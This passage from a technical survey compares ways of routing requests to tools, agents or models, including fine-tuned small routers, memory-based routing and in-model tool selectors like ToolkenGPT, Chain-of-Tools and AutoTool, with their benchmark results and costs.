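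Cheng and colleagues gave four models the same two-stage prompts before and after fine-tuning, on a smaller set of apparently 64 requests. After training, three of the models chose the right agent less often, by three requests each, while Llama2-7B improved by two. Three of the four gave exact arguments more often. The good choices seem to come mostly from the two-stage prompt, with training mainly teaching the output format.

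In one test, 50 requests were sent on to MiniMax M2.5, a large general model, and the system picked the right agent for 47 of them, the same number that the trained Qwen2.5-7B picked correctly alone.

A much smaller model did better against general models in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work with Valyu, a company whose search service has 11 specialised agents for fields such as health, patents and genomics. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 56,000 queries to write a single number that encodes which agents to call. Web search counts as 1 and academic search as 2, so 3 means both. The model also writes keywords and dates for the search.

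After that step the model matched the labels for 89.4% of queries, but it had learned only which topic belongs to which agent. Training therefore continued with reinforcement learning on 11,000 queries, in which the chosen agent ran its search and a language model graded the results. For example, when a user asks for a structural analysis of a protein, the word "protein" suggests the genomics agent, and both general models in the comparison chose it. The trained router chose academic search, where the literature on protein structure is found.

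The trained router's searches scored 0.771 on nDCG at 10, against 0.594 for Amazon's Nova Lite and 0.552 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The router took 120 milliseconds on average to choose, compared with 684 for Nova Lite and 2,457 for Haiku. Nova Lite and Haiku are both small, fast models, so these results don't show how the router compares with the strongest models.

The quality score also gives limited information because it compares the order of the ten results only with the best possible order of the same ten. Ten barely relevant results score a perfect 1, and a search with nothing relevant scores 0. Nova Lite's median was 0.926 but its mean was 0.594, which would fit about 40% of its queries scoring 0 and most of the others scoring close to 1. The gap therefore probably reflects how often a search found anything. Wrong dates may account for some of the empty searches. When asked about clinical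 trials in 2024, Haiku set the dates to April 2025 through April 2026.

### Knowing how the candidates perform

Kondapalli and colleagues' router had learned how well each agent's searches turn out, an advantage that no prompt gave its rivals. *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such knowledge helps in a related problem, choosing which of eight language models should do a coding task.

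In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the router, and only the information it could read varied. Given the task and short descriptions of the models, it averaged 41.41. Adding the task's category, such as bug fixing, barely changed the score (41.18), but adding each model's past average in every category raised it to 47.74. A lookup table that always picks the past winner in the category scored 47.50, so nearly all of the gain came from the past scores rather than Sonnet's reasoning about them. Without those scores, Sonnet's routing did worse than using Claude Opus 4.6 for every task, which scored 43.83.

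Router size hardly mattered. Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters all scored between 46.2 and 46.7. The routers differed only on a kind of task absent from the training data, 176 long jobs in which an agent works on a whole code repository.

| Way of choosing the model | Familiar kinds of task | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.75 | 31.25 |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83 | 57.14 |
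| Logistic regression on the task's words | 47.26 | 19.64 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B | 46.41 | 55.36 |
| ACRouter, which records and reuses results | 49.98 | 62.50 |
| Best model for each task | 57.00 | 75.89 |

The simple classifier matched the fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks but did worse than random choice on the new kind. ACRouter, proposed by Zhou, Tang and colleagues, combines the fine-tuned 0.8B model with a memory. It checks each result, by running the code where possible, and looks up the ten most similar past tasks before the next choice. ACRouter kept its lead on the new tasks. However, GPT-5.4 alone scored 75.00 on them in a later run, so routing could add little when one model was dominant.

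Tools differ from models in that no single tool could do every job. The lesson about missing information may still apply, because a tool's description gives its purpose but rarely its failure rate. ToolNet's weights, which fall when a tool stops working, provide this kind of information.

### Selectors inside the model

A router is a second model that the agent has to call. Some researchers have instead built tool selection into the model that does the reasoning, which also keeps the tool definitions out of the context.

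ToolkenGPT gives each tool a token of its own in the model's vocabulary. When the model is about to write its next token, it has an internal vector $\mathbf{h}$, called a hidden state, and gives every word a probability based on the product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that word's vector. ToolkenGPT adds one learned vector per tool to the same competition:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{h}}}{\sum_{v} e^{\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{h}} + \sum_{t'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{t'} \cdot \mathbf{h}}}$$

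The sums run over all words $v$ and all tools $t'$. If a tool's token is selected, the system calls that tool. Training adjusts only the tool vectors, so the model keeps its other abilities. But a tool without training examples has no useful vector, so the model can never pick it.

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction by computing the tool vectors from descriptions. It also left the language model unchanged and trained three small modules that read its hidden states. The first decides, before each token of an answer, whether to call a tool. If it decides to, the second computes a vector from the question and the answer so far, and the third computes one from each tool's description. The tool whose vector has the highest dot product with the second module's vector is chosen. This is embedding retrieval with vectors derived from the agent's own model.

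A test with LLaMA2-7B, an old model, compared Chain-of-Tools and ToolkenGPT on 1,836 tools, each of which looks up one kind of fact. For the 999 tools that also appeared in the training data, Chain-of-Tools chose correctly 35.1% of the time and ToolkenGPT 23.8%. For the 837 new tools, the figures were 10.4% and 0.0%. A random choice would almost never be right, so Chain-of-Tools had learned something that carries over to new tools, but its accuracy on them is far too low for practical use.

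A second system named AutoTool, unrelated to Jia and Li's, trains the whole model. In Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), *AutoTool*, the model first writes a short reason for needing a tool and then a special token. The system compares that token's vector $\mathbf{e}'$ with a vector $\mathbf{e}_k$ for each tool and picks with probability

$$P(t_k) = \frac{e^{-\gamma \lVert \mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_k \rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma \lVert \mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}_j \rVert^2}}$$

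With $\gamma = 1$ and squared distances of 0.2 to `cancel_order` and 1.0 to `cancel_meeting`, the probabilities are 69% and 31%. A larger $\gamma$ gives the closer tool a higher probability.

Zou, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with 460 tools and then gave it 886 others. With only the new tools, its scores on competition mathematics and on questions that need several searches were less than 2% lower than with all the tools. Chain-of-Tools' result looks much worse, but its test was harder because it had to name one particular tool out of 1,836. Zou, Yang and colleagues' tools are mostly code runners, search engines and image readers, and an unfamiliar search engine can answer the same question as a familiar one.

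Training for tool choice also improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning. Across nine benchmarks, AutoTool scored an average of 1.2 points higher than ARPO, the strongest rival training method. All three systems need access to the model's internal vectors, so developers cannot use them with models from OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas a separate router works with any agent.

### Conditions under which training has paid

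Training has helped most when the test resembled the training data. ACE-Router's training covered the tools it was tested on, and Kondapalli and colleagues drew training and test queries from the same search service. Outside the training domain, simple classifiers did worse than random choice, and a retriever fine-tuned mostly on web interfaces did worse than a general embedding model on Superhuman's office tools. Routers that take the tool definitions as text input, such as the Qwen models from both groups named Zhou, have done better on new material.

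The successful routers also had a lot of labelled data, from about 15,000 examples for ACE-Router to 56,000 queries at Valyu. COLT used 90 labelled requests, but it adapts an embedding model and does not train a language model to choose. The quality of the data matters too. On a set of 234 tools, Wu and colleagues' method chose correctly 93.8% of the time after training on the benchmark's own questions, and 43.6% after training on questions written by ChatGPT. For ToolkenGPT the figures were 93.4% and 20.6%. Developers without records of real use should therefore expect generated data to work less well than it did for ACE-Router, and test the router on real requests.

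How well a router copes with a changing catalogue depends on how it gives its answer. Valyu's router writes a number in which each agent has a fixed place, so it cannot call a twelfth agent until it is retrained. ToolkenGPT also needs training for each new tool. ACE-Router and Meta's models can at least read a new definition. A router that learns from outcomes is partly limited by new tools. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* describes a lightweight vector-based selector that chose among similar tools with 83.4% accuracy, 14 points better than an early version of ChatGPT. However, the selector needs records of a tool's successes and failures before it improves on plain vector search.

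Small routers save less money than the difference in model size suggests. Zhou, Tang and colleagues ran a router with 0.8 billion parameters on a rented graphics processor and put its cost at $0.054 per million tokens, assuming the processor is always busy. Cached input to GPT-5.6 Luna costs less than half as much, so a general model that reads an unchanging tool list from the cache can be cheaper. Small routers can more easily gain an advantage in speed. Valyu's router answered 99% of requests within 180 milliseconds, while the slowest 1% of Haiku's answers took about seven seconds or more. But small models aren't always fast. AgentGate's Qwen2.5-7B needed about 3.2 seconds per request to write out its two stages.
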